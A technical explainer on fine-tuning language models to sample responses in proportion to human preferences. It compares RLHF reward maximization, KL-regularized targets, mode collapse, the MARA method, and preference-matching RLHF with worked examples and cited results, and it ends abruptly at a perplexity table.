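# Fine-tuning language models to sample in proportion to preference

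## Maximizing reward and matching a distribution

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training language models such as ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text, collect people's judgments about which of its responses they like better, and adjust the model to produce more of what people liked. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most versions push the model toward whichever response has the highest score. A smaller family of methods aims to produce responses in proportion to people's preferences, so if 70 percent of people prefer one response and 30 percent prefer another, the model should give the first about 70 percent of the time and the second about 30 percent.

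Both aims treat a language model as a probability distribution. The model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a given prompt, the model therefore defines a distribution π(y) over all possible responses y, and asking it a question draws one sample from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, such a rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF usually treats the whole response as one action, with one reward at the end.

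### From comparisons to scores

The reward comes from comparisons. Labelers see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. To turn these picks into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r(y) and assumes that a labeler picks y₁ over y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

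where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding the same constant to both changes nothing. A gap of zero means an even split, a gap of about 2.2 means 90:10, and a split of 51:49 corresponds to a gap of log(51/49), or about 0.04.

A reward model is a network that computes r(y), usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected comparisons. This is ordinary maximum likelihood, so with enough data and a good fit, the score gaps reproduce the splits among labelers, and the gap is smaller when a minority disagrees than when all labelers agree.

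Disagreement of this kind is common. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23 and 37 percent from two early labeling projects. The reward model does lose some information about this disagreement. Each labeler may have a private reward function, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, but training fits one function to the pooled choices. A 51:49 split gives a score gap of 0.04 whether it comes from two firm camps of nearly equal size or from a population in which everyone is close to indifferent.

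The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: a labeler picks the best response with probability proportional to exp(r), sets it aside, picks again from the remainder, and so on. With two responses this is Bradley–Terry again. The first pick on its own has probability

P(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

with the sum over every response in the pool. One consequence is that the odds between two responses stay the same whatever else joins the pool, which is a strong assumption about how people choose.

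### What maximization does to a 51:49 split

Xiao and colleagues motivate their work with a very small example. A prompt has two possible responses, and 51 percent of labelers prefer y₁. A faithful reward model gives y₁ a lead of 0.04. Let q be the probability that the policy produces y₁. The expected reward is then

q·r(y₁) + (1 − q)·r(y₂) = r(y₂) + 0.04q,

which is a straight line in q with its highest point at q = 1. The best policy by this measure gives the majority response every time. The size of the lead makes no difference to where the optimum lies; a lead of 4 and a lead of 0.0004 both send q to 1. Xiao and colleagues prove the general version for any number of responses and call it almost trivial, since a weighted average is largest when all the weight sits on the largest value.

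Entropy measures what has gone missing. The entropy of a policy is

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y),

which is zero for a policy that always gives the same response and log n for one that spreads evenly over n responses. A 51:49 policy has an entropy of 0.693 in natural-log units, almost exactly the maximum for two responses. After maximization it is zero.

In practice training approaches this optimum through sampling. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, rests on the identity

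∇ E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇ log π(y)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, R(y) is a reward that does not itself depend on those parameters, and both averages run over responses sampled from the policy. The identity follows from the calculus rule ∇π = π ∇ log π. As a recipe it is short: sample some responses, score them, and move the parameters in the direction that makes each response more likely, by an amount proportional to its reward. Most implementations first subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, which cuts the noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

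In the two-response example, with a single parameter θ and q = σ(θ), the expected gradient is 0.04·q(1 − q). This is positive for every q strictly between 0 and 1, including q = 0.51, so nothing in the objective makes training settle at 0.51. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward objective itself.

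Several answers can tie for the highest reward, for example when an automatic checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that any mixture of correct answers then earns the maximum expected reward. A policy that always repeats one correct solution scores as well as one that varies its solutions, so maximizing reward favors neither.

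### Choosing a distribution to aim at

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts reward maximization with distribution matching, in which the developer specifies a target distribution p over responses and then trains the policy to minimize some measure of its difference from p. Some requirements, such as that half of all generated texts mention women, can be expressed as a target distribution but not as a score for a single text.

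Developers usually define a target distribution p by dividing an unnormalized score P(y), such as exp(r(y)), by the partition function Z = Σ P(y), so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z by direct summation is infeasible because there are too many possible responses. The Llama-2 models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. So a developer can compute P(y) for any particular response but cannot readily draw samples from p. Targets of this kind are called energy-based targets.

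The usual measures of difference are the two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences:

Forward KL: KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/π(y)]

Reverse KL: KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/p(y)]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy and target agree and positive otherwise. *FlowCPO* (2026), a paper on preference training for flow-based generative models, explains that they differ in which distribution they average over. Forward KL averages over the target's responses, so it is large when the policy misses something the target includes. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so a good response that the policy rarely produces has little effect on it.

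Take a target with two peaks: probability 0.495 on each of two good responses, A and B, and 0.01 on a bad one, C. Suppose the policy has found only the first peak and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The term for C vanishes in both sums, because policy and target agree there. What remains is

Forward KL = 0.495 log(0.495/0.98) + 0.495 log(0.495/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.93 = 1.59

Reverse KL = 0.98 log(0.98/0.495) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.495) = 0.67 − 0.04 = 0.63

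An indiscriminate policy that gives each response a third makes a useful comparison.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One peak (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Even spread (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The two measures rank the policies in opposite orders. The even spread has a much lower forward KL, even though a third of its output is bad, while the one-peak policy has a lower reverse KL, even though it puts almost no probability on B. As the one-peak policy moves its remaining probability onto A, its forward KL grows without limit, while its reverse KL only approaches −log 0.495, about 0.70. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves more generally that, for a target made of separate peaks, a policy identical to one peak has a reverse KL of −log of that peak's weight, so matching the heaviest peak gives the lowest value. Because of this difference, researchers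 call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

The direction of the divergence matters only when the policy cannot represent the target or when training stops short of the optimum. Both divergences reach zero at π = p, so if the target is representable and optimization is perfect, the policy covers both peaks under either one.

Reverse KL is also convenient because it needs only samples from the policy, which are easy to generate. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives this as the reason standard reinforcement learning uses reverse KL, and treats forward KL as intractable. That seems too strong, since Korbak and colleagues work with a method that minimizes forward KL by reweighting samples from the policy, although its gradients can be noisy.

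### The target inside standard RLHF

RLHF in its standard form does not maximize reward alone. It maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model, normally the model as it stood before preference training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy near its starting point and a smaller one leaves it freer to chase reward. Developers added the penalty because reward models are imperfect and a policy that optimizes hard against one can drift into text that scores well and reads badly.

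This looks like reward maximization with a brake on it. Korbak and colleagues show that it is also distribution matching, and the argument takes only a few lines. Write the penalty out and collect the terms:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

= −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

Now define the distribution

p_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

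and substitute it in:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖p_β).

Because Z does not depend on the policy, raising J is equivalent to lowering the reverse KL from the policy to p_β. The unique best policy is therefore p_β. This uniqueness also settles ties, since p_β keeps the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded responses.

So standard RLHF also has a target distribution, obtained by multiplying the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward. In the 51:49 example, suppose the reference model gives the majority response y₁ 20 percent of the time. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives it 21 percent of the time, and with β = 0.01, 93 percent. Both figures depend on the split among labelers, but also on the reference model's probabilities and the developer's choice of β.

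Lambert observes that KL penalties have become less common as the field has moved toward rewards from automatic checkers, and that many training recipes for reasoning models turn them off entirely. When β is zero, the derivation no longer applies. The objective is then expected reward alone, which is a straight line in the two-response example and stays the same however probability is divided among responses that a checker scores equally.

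### Whether the target is right and whether training reaches it

For any of these methods, we can ask whether a policy that sampled exactly from the target distribution would represent what people prefer. The answer depends on how well the Bradley–Terry model describes human choice, whose choices went into the reward model, and whether the reference model belongs in the formula. It doesn't depend on how training goes, which is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse.

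The derivation above finds the best policy among all possible distributions, but a real network trained by gradient steps may fall well short of it. Xiao and colleagues take as working hypotheses that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that optimization finds the global optimum. Dymetman calls the corresponding failures a misspecification gap, when the family of policies does not contain the target, and an optimization gap, when gradient methods do not find the best member of the family.

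Dymetman demonstrates both on a problem small enough to compute exactly, with 27 three-token sequences and a reward of 1 whenever the first token equals the last. His policy chooses the third token by looking only at the second, so it cannot represent the target. With β = 0.01, the target spreads over the nine valid sequences, with an entropy of about 2.0. The trained policy puts 99.6 percent of its probability on a single sequence, with an entropy of 0.04. Minimizing reverse KL selects this collapsed policy even though others in the same restricted family come much closer to the target, so the restriction alone does not explain the result. When he lifts the restriction so that the family contains the target, gradient training that starts from the reference model still collapses if β is small. This small example shows that the mechanism exists, but not how often it operates in large models.

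Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that language models often put more than 99 percent of their probability on a population's dominant opinion. This may be because the objective had a lopsided target and training reached it, in which case better optimization would not help and the objective needs to change. Training could also have collapsed on the way to a balanced target, in which case changing the target would not help. The model's outputs look the same in both cases, so to tell them apart a developer has to compare the policy with its target as well as with the population.

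## Which distribution is proportional to preference

A developer has to choose a target distribution before anyone can check a policy against it. Several distributions could reasonably be called proportional to preference, and they can differ widely even when a prompt has only two possible responses.

### Five candidate targets

The preference-matching target gives each response the probability

p(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

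where the sum runs over every possible response to the prompt. This is the Plackett–Luce formula for a labeler's first pick, reused as a rule for how often the model should produce each response. Xiao and colleagues define preference matching by this formula, and an objective that adds an entropy bonus of weight one to the reward has it as its optimum.

The reference-weighted target is p_β from the previous section, the one that standard RLHF aims at. It is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

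A reward-proportional target is R(y)/Σ R(y′), where R is a nonnegative reward. GFlowNets are a family of methods for training samplers toward such targets. If a developer uses Bradley–Terry scores as R, adding a constant to every score changes the shares, even though it leaves the predicted choices unchanged. For example, scores of 1 and 2 give shares of 33 and 67 percent, while scores of 11 and 12, which describe the same preferences, give 48 and 52 percent.

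A filtered target keeps only the responses that pass some check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. It is proportional to π_ref(y) for responses that pass and zero for the rest, so the passing responses keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

A flat target gives the same probability to every response whose reward reaches a threshold. Responses below the threshold get less, and how much less depends on the version.

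Suppose that A and B are the only possible responses, that 70 percent of people prefer B, and that the reference model produces B 10 percent of the time. B's score lead is log(70/30), or about 0.85. The odds for B are 7 to 3 among people and 1 to 9 in the reference model. At β = 1, the reference-weighted target multiplies these odds, which gives 7 to 27. At β = 0.1, it raises the people's odds to the tenth power before multiplying, which gives about 530 to 1.

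| Target | Share of B |
|---|---|
| Preference-matching | 70% |
| Reference-weighted, β = 1 | 20.6% |
| Reference-weighted, β = 0.1 | 99.8% |
| Reward-proportional, R = exp(r) | 70% |
| Reward-proportional, R = r, with A's score set to 1 | 65% |
| Filtered, both responses pass | 10% |
| Filtered, only B passes | 100% |
| Flat, both responses reach the threshold | 50% |

### When two targets coincide

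The preference-matching and reference-weighted targets are the same distribution if β = 1 and the reference model gives every response equal probability. Xiao and colleagues point out that a trained language model is far from uniform, so this case has little practical use. More generally, the two targets are equal exactly when π_ref(y) is proportional to exp((1 − 1/β)r(y)). For β below 1, the coefficient of r(y) is negative, so the reference model would have to favor the responses that people like less.

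Xiao and colleagues measured how far real reference models are from uniform by generating two responses per prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and computing one response's share of the pair's combined probability. This share was usually close to 0 or 1 under the reference model, while the reward model's shares took many values in between. They suspect that length is responsible, because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If tokens have an average probability of one half, 20 extra tokens make a response about a million times less likely. It is therefore hard to interpret the measurement as a bias against particular opinions. Long responses are individually rare partly because there are so many of them, and a model could express two opinions equally often overall even if any two wordings differed a millionfold in probability.

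GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive a formula that covers both targets. If an objective has a KL penalty of weight β and an entropy bonus of weight η, its target is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η)).

With η = 0 this is the reference-weighted target, and with β = 0 and η = 1 it is the preference-matching target. In the example, setting both weights to 0.5 gives B a 44 percent share, between the 20.6 percent it gets under the first target and the 70 percent it gets under the second.

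When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the reference-weighted target approaches the filtered target as β approaches zero, because the weight of a failing response relative to a passing one is multiplied by exp(−1/β), which goes to zero. The filtered target matches a flat target over the passing responses only if the reference model produces all of them equally often.

### From pairwise shares to sampling shares

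The case for the preference-matching target begins with the observation that 70 percent of labelers picked B and ends with the claim that the model should produce B 70 percent of the time. With only two responses this can look immediate. With all the responses a language model could write, it takes five premises:

1. A labeler's pick shows which response the labeler prefers.
2. A single score per response reproduces the split for every pair.
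3. The odds between two responses stay the same whatever else is in the pool. This is the independence assumption in Luce's model of choice.
4. The pool contains every possible token sequence, and each sequence counts as a separate option.
5. The model should produce a response as often as people would choose it.

Noise can make labelers' picks differ from their preferences. Like the earlier 51:49 split, a 70:30 split in favor of B over A could come from two firm camps or from people who each waver, picking B 70 percent of the time. It could also come from people who all prefer B but carelessly choose at random in 60 percent of comparisons. In that case, a model that gives A 30 percent of the time is reproducing mistakes. Comparing labelers with each other can't distinguish the three populations, because two randomly chosen labelers agree 58 percent of the time in each. Asking the same labeler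 twice can identify firm camps, whose members always repeat their answer, but it can't separate indecision from carelessness, because wavering and careless labelers both repeat their answer 58 percent of the time.

A single score can't represent a cycle. If two thirds of people pick A over B, two thirds pick B over C, and two thirds pick C over A, then with equal numbers of comparisons the best Bradley–Terry fit scores all three the same and predicts an even split for every pair. Bradley–Terry also assumes that choice probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score r. Xiao and colleagues extend their method to models that replace the exponential with another positive, increasing function g(r), which makes the matching target proportional to g(r). They leave open which function describes people best.

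Luce's independence assumption makes it possible to convert two-way splits into shares of a larger pool. Without it, pairwise data don't determine how many people favor each response. If half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50:50 and B is nobody's favorite. If people are instead spread evenly over all six possible rankings, every pair still splits 50:50, but B is the favorite of a third of them. The preference-matching target gives B a third of the samples in both cases.

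*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) drops the assumption and considers all the populations that could have produced the pairwise data. Anyone whose favorite is B picks B in every comparison that includes it, so the share of people who favor B can't exceed B's smallest pairwise share. In the three-response example, this allows anything from 0 to 50 percent. With only two responses, the pairwise data determines the shares exactly, so the 70:30 example alone makes proportionality look simpler than it is.

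Paraphrases cause a more practical failure. Suppose people split evenly between tea and coffee, and a model asked to suggest a drink can word the tea suggestion three ways and the coffee suggestion only one way. If people don't care about the wording, all four responses have the same score, so the preference-matching target gives each 25 percent and suggests tea 75 percent of the time. People choosing from the same four responses would presumably still split evenly between the drinks. In general, an idea with n wordings that each score r gets a share proportional to n·exp(r). Subtracting log n from each wording's score would fix this, but a developer would have to know which responses mean the same thing.

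The reference-weighted target handles this case better. If the reference model suggests tea half the time, extra wordings only split that half into smaller parts, so with equal scores the target stays at 50:50. The reference model's probabilities thus correct for the number of ways of saying something, although the model can also be a source of bias, which is how Xiao and colleagues treat it. A flat target lacks this correction and, like the preference-matching target, gives tea a probability of 75 percent.

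Near-duplicates also affect the reward model. Since labelers rarely see the same response twice, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) focuses on approximate clones, such as a response with one adjective swapped for a synonym. The formal criterion in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* is that a near-duplicate added to the data should get nearly the same score as the original, and the other scores should barely change. Standard Bradley–Terry training doesn't meet this criterion, but a weighted and regularized version does if people's choice probabilities vary smoothly from one response to a similar one.

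The preference-matching target still fails when the reward model gives a duplicate the original's score and changes no other score. Because the target is proportional to exp(r), the duplicate gets as large a share as the original. If tea starts at 50 percent, its total share rises to 67 percent with a second wording and 75 percent with a third.

Counting every token sequence as an option causes even more trouble when most of the options are bad. Suppose a prompt has ten good responses with a score of 5 and a million poor ones with a score of 0. A good response beats a poor one in 99.3 percent of comparisons. The preference-matching target nevertheless gives the ten good responses a combined share of only

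10·e⁵ / (10·e⁵ + 1,000,000) = 1,484 / 1,001,484 ≈ 0.15 percent.

To reach a combined share of one half, the good responses would need a score of about 11.5, which means winning 99.999 percent of comparisons. A developer would need hundreds of thousands of labels on such pairs to measure a rate that high. A million is also small compared with the roughly 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, which the reward model has little basis for scoring because labelers compare responses that a language model wrote.

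Xiao and colleagues address this problem by applying the matching formula only to responses to which the reference model assigns high enough probability. The reference-weighted target addresses it by weighting each response by its probability under π_ref. If the reference model gives the ten good responses a combined probability of 10 percent, the target at β = 1 gives them 94 percent.

Even if all the descriptive premises held, it wouldn't follow that the model should copy the distribution of choices. Suppose a question has one correct answer, which labelers pick over any given wrong answer 90 percent of the time. The preference-matching target is then wrong 10 percent of the time if the pool contains one wrong answer, and half the time if it contains nine. If a reliable checker filters out the wrong answers, the target is never wrong. Xiao and colleagues accept this restriction and ask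 for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or preference. Someone then has to sort the prompts, and a request for a drink suggestion is easier to sort than a request for medical advice that mixes facts with personal priorities.

Even on matters of opinion, proportionality isn't the only defensible rule. A developer could instead train the model to always give the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other in a majority vote, when one exists. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* includes an adjustable setting that moves the policy between proportional shares and the Condorcet winner. The choice of setting is a judgment about the model's purpose and can't be determined from comparison data.

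### Why KL-regularized targets concentrate

In the two-response example, the reference-weighted target at β = 0.1 produced the majority response 99.8 percent of the time, with no failure of training involved. GX-Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that targets this concentrated are common in practice. Their analysis starts from the ratio between two responses, in which the partition function cancels:

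log [p_β(y₁)/p_β(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β.

If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, the ratio of their probabilities in the target distribution depends only on the reward gap and β. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the higher-reward response is e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus with an equally small weight has the same effect, even without a reference model. The preference-matching target avoids this by fixing the weight at one, so a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response only about 1.1 times as likely.

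*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. It proves that if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, then so does the optimal policy. The proof is sound, but nonzero probability is too weak a standard for diversity, because a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

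The target keeps equally rewarded answers in their reference proportions, whatever the value of β, which can lead to a different kind of concentration. If the reference model uses one proof strategy a thousand times as often as another that earns the same reward, so does the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as mode collapse by construction, which seems a little strong, because the target is exactly as varied as the reference model's correct answers.

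Both results also hold, in a modified form, for a forward-KL regularizer. Some developers penalize KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref), hoping to benefit from the mass-covering behavior of forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then belongs to a different family of distributions:

p(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. This formula assumes that the reference model can produce at least one of the highest-reward responses. Two responses with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward and the probability piles up there. In the 70:30 example, this target gives B 26.5 percent at β = 1 and 89.5 percent at β = 0.1, so it concentrates more slowly than the reverse-KL version but in the same direction. They also prove that, for general rewards,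 the gradient of this objective is not the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed target. The mass-covering argument for forward KL therefore doesn't carry over to using it as a regularizer.

### Flattening the target with MARA

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, the advantages can cancel. The ratio formula gives them equal probability exactly when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)].

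GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with 100 possible outputs. One peak had a reward of 0.75 and a log reference probability of about −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1 and a log reference probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts that the more likely peak under the target distribution changes at β ≈ 0.13, and the trained policy did switch peaks between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

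Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that this equality holds for all good responses at once. The developer sets a threshold τ, either as a constant or as an upper percentile of the rewards in a batch. Among the sampled responses that reach τ, the algorithm picks as its anchor z the one that the reference model finds most likely. Every response that reaches τ then receives the reward

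R̄(y) = R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)],

and responses below τ keep their original reward. A good response that the reference model rarely produces thus gets a bonus that makes up for its rarity. Substituting R̄ into the reference-weighted target shows the effect:

π_ref(y) exp(R̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so all responses above the threshold have the same probability. Below the threshold, the target keeps its usual reference-weighted scores.

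MARA does not match preferences above the threshold. If A and B both reach τ, the 70:30 split becomes 50:50, and so would a 99:1 split. This suits tasks where all passing answers are equally good, but is less suitable for questions of opinion.

In the simplest language-model experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Both numbers earned the same reward of 1 when correctly formatted. With ordinary KL regularization, all but one run across a range of β values and random seeds ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored. With MARA, many runs learned the format and produced the two numbers about equally often.

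The target explains only part of the collapse under ordinary regularization. With equal rewards, it keeps the reference model's ratio between 1 and 2, so it can explain a lean toward 1. It can't explain runs that settled on 2, or complete collapse unless the reference model hardly ever produced a 2. Something in the optimization must also have contributed. Dymetman describes one possible mechanism for pass-or-fail rewards. The difference between two policies' reverse KL to the target equals the difference in their KL from the reference model minus 1/β times the difference in their pass rates. At β = 0.01, a pass rate one percentage point higher offsets one extra unit of KL. If the model can't make all its outputs pass, a policy that repeats one reliable answer can therefore have a lower reverse KL to the target than a varied policy that fails slightly more often.

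A second experiment used open-ended chat, where no checker exists. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user prompts with a learned reward model and compared MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard policy-gradient algorithms. They then sampled ten responses to each held-out prompt, scored them with a different reward model, and estimated how many distinct ideas each set of ten contained.

| Model | Training reward | Held-out reward | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct ideas |
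|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The forward-KL version of MARA did best on held-out reward and on distinct ideas. The reverse-KL version's lead over RLOO in distinct ideas is about one standard error (roughly 0.25), so it may be due to chance. Semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the responses are in an embedding space, fell below the base model's level in every trained model, including MARA.

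The remaining experiments were in drug discovery, where a model writes molecules as text and each reward evaluation is expensive. GX-Chen and colleagues replaced the rewards in REINVENT, an established algorithm for this task, with MARA's and gave each version 10,000 reward evaluations. On one task, MARA found 6,834 unique molecules with a reward above 0.80, while REINVENT found 6,569. On a harder task with a threshold of 0.85, MARA found 1,235 and REINVENT found 1,098. Broader structural variety didn't improve. On the first task, a measure of how many dissimilar groups the molecules form fell from 67 with REINVENT to 59 with MARA.

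These yields come from one value of sigma, a REINVENT parameter that scales the reward. In the appendix, with sigma doubled, REINVENT had the higher average yield in three of four comparisons, including 1,488 against 1,404 on the harder task at 0.85. The project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes MARA as improving diversity with no loss in quality. The number-picking runs fit that description well, but the gains in chat and drug discovery are smaller and depend on the measure and the settings.

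## Entropy regularizers that match the reward model

Preference matching requires a training objective whose optimum is proportional to exp(r), with no factor from the reference model. Xiao and colleagues derive such an objective for a method they call preference-matching RLHF, or PM RLHF. The method keeps the reward model and policy-gradient training of standard RLHF but replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They also prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the result, no other function of a response's probability would produce this optimum.

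### Deriving the regularizer

The derivation starts from an objective with a blank in it:

E[r(y) + R(π(y))],

where R is an unknown function of the probability that the policy gives to the sampled response. For a prompt with k possible responses, write πᵢ and rᵢ for the probability and the score of response i. The objective is then

Σ πᵢ [rᵢ + R(πᵢ)], with Σ πᵢ = 1.

This step uses both working hypotheses from earlier. Unlimited expressiveness lets the πᵢ vary freely, and perfect optimization means we can find where training ends by using calculus on the πᵢ.

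At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective, so the derivative with respect to πᵢ has the same value c for every response:

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) = c.

Now require this optimum to be the preference-matching target, πᵢ = exp(rᵢ)/S, where S is the sum of exp(r) over all k responses. Taking logarithms gives rᵢ = log πᵢ + log S, and substituting this removes the reward from the equation:

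R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) = −log πᵢ + constant.

The same R has to work for every prompt and every set of rewards, so the equation must hold at any probability π between 0 and 1. Differentiating with respect to π removes the constant:

πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0.

The first two terms are the second derivative of πR, so (πR)″ = −1/π. Integrating twice and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

Neither constant affects the optimum. C₁ adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does, because probabilities sum to one. The term C₂/π is multiplied by π in the average, so it adds C₂ for each response, or kC₂ in total. What remains is −log π, whose average is the entropy of the policy, and PM RLHF therefore maximizes

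E[r(y)] + H(π).

The algebra used to derive the target of standard RLHF also confirms this result. The objective here equals log S − KL(π‖p), where p is the preference-matching target, so p is its unique optimum.

Xiao and colleagues also consider regularizers that depend on both the response and its probability. C₂ can then differ between responses, but C₁ must be the same for all of them. This rules out the KL penalty even at β = 1, where it contributes −log π(y) + log π_ref(y), because the second term varies between responses. Other f-divergences from the reference model, such as the forward-KL regularizer in the previous section, also fail because the reference probabilities remain in the optimum.

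### Why the entropy coefficient is one

If the entropy bonus has a coefficient η, the optimal policy samples each response with probability proportional to exp(r/η). When preferences split 70:30, only η = 1 gives the majority response 70 percent of the samples, while η = 0.5 gives it 84 percent and η = 2 gives it 60 percent.

The older methods of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning use the same objective but leave η for the developer to tune, usually to improve exploration or final reward. Xiao and colleagues call their objective tuning-free and present the absence of this parameter as the main difference.

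The coefficient η = 1 is correct only on the reward scale set by Bradley–Terry training, where a gap of 0.85 stands for a 70:30 split. If a developer halves all the rewards to stabilize training, the matching coefficient becomes 0.5. If the reward model is overconfident and gives a gap of 1.7 for a 70:30 split, the coefficient should be 2.

In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues divide the learned reward by a tuning parameter β, which has the same effect as setting the entropy coefficient to β. They try β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and justify this as calibration because reward models often overfit the comparison data. But overfitting usually exaggerates the gaps between rewards, and correcting that would take a β above 1. With β = 0.1 every gap becomes ten times wider, so a perfectly matched policy would turn a 70:30 split into 99.98 to 0.02. In the appendix, they call almost the same outcome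 preference collapse when standard RLHF produces it with β = 0.1. A β below 1 could still be right if the reward model understates the gaps, which is possible here because its training stopped early. A developer could check this by comparing the predicted splits with the observed ones on held-out comparisons.

The extension to other choice models, in which a positive increasing function g replaces the exponential, has a mathematical problem in the May 2024 version of the paper. The proof assumes that rᵢ equals g⁻¹(πᵢ) plus a constant. This holds for the exponential, where dividing by the sum of the scores only shifts the logarithm, but not for other functions. Take g(r) = r and two responses with scores of 1 and 3, so the target is 25:75. The paper's formula gives the regularizer R(π) = −π/2. With q as the probability of the better response, the objective is

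3q + (1 − q) − ½[q² + (1 − q)²],

and its slope, 3 − 2q, is positive all the way to q = 1. The best policy always gives the better response. The repair is simple: using log g(r) as the reward and keeping the ordinary entropy bonus produces a target proportional to g(r).

### Entropy in a preference game

Some alignment methods don't use a reward model and instead treat pairwise preferences as a game. Xiao and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Munos and colleagues that looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. In the basic game, each player's policy produces a response, and the player's payoff is the probability that a labeler prefers that response.

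Suppose again that 51 percent of people prefer y₁ to y₂. Producing y₁ is then the better move whatever the opponent does, so both players always produce it, just as a model that maximizes reward would.

An entropy bonus prevents the collapse but doesn't by itself produce matching. If a share p of people prefer y₁ and each player receives an entropy bonus of weight η, the equilibrium log-odds of y₁ are (p − ½)/η, but matching requires log[p/(1 − p)]. With η = 0.25, these values are close near an even split, and a 70 percent majority gets 69 percent of the samples. A 90 percent majority gets only 83 percent, and no single η gives both majorities their exact share.

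Matching becomes exact if the payoff is the log-odds of winning and η = 1. But under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds are r(y₁) − r(y₂), so neither player can influence the opponent's score, and each solves the PM RLHF problem separately.

### The plain version produces unnatural text

Xiao and colleagues found that training directly on E[r] + H(π) did not produce human-like text. They measured this with perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability a model gives each token. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

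| Model | PM RLHF | KL RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 2343.56 | about 7.2 |
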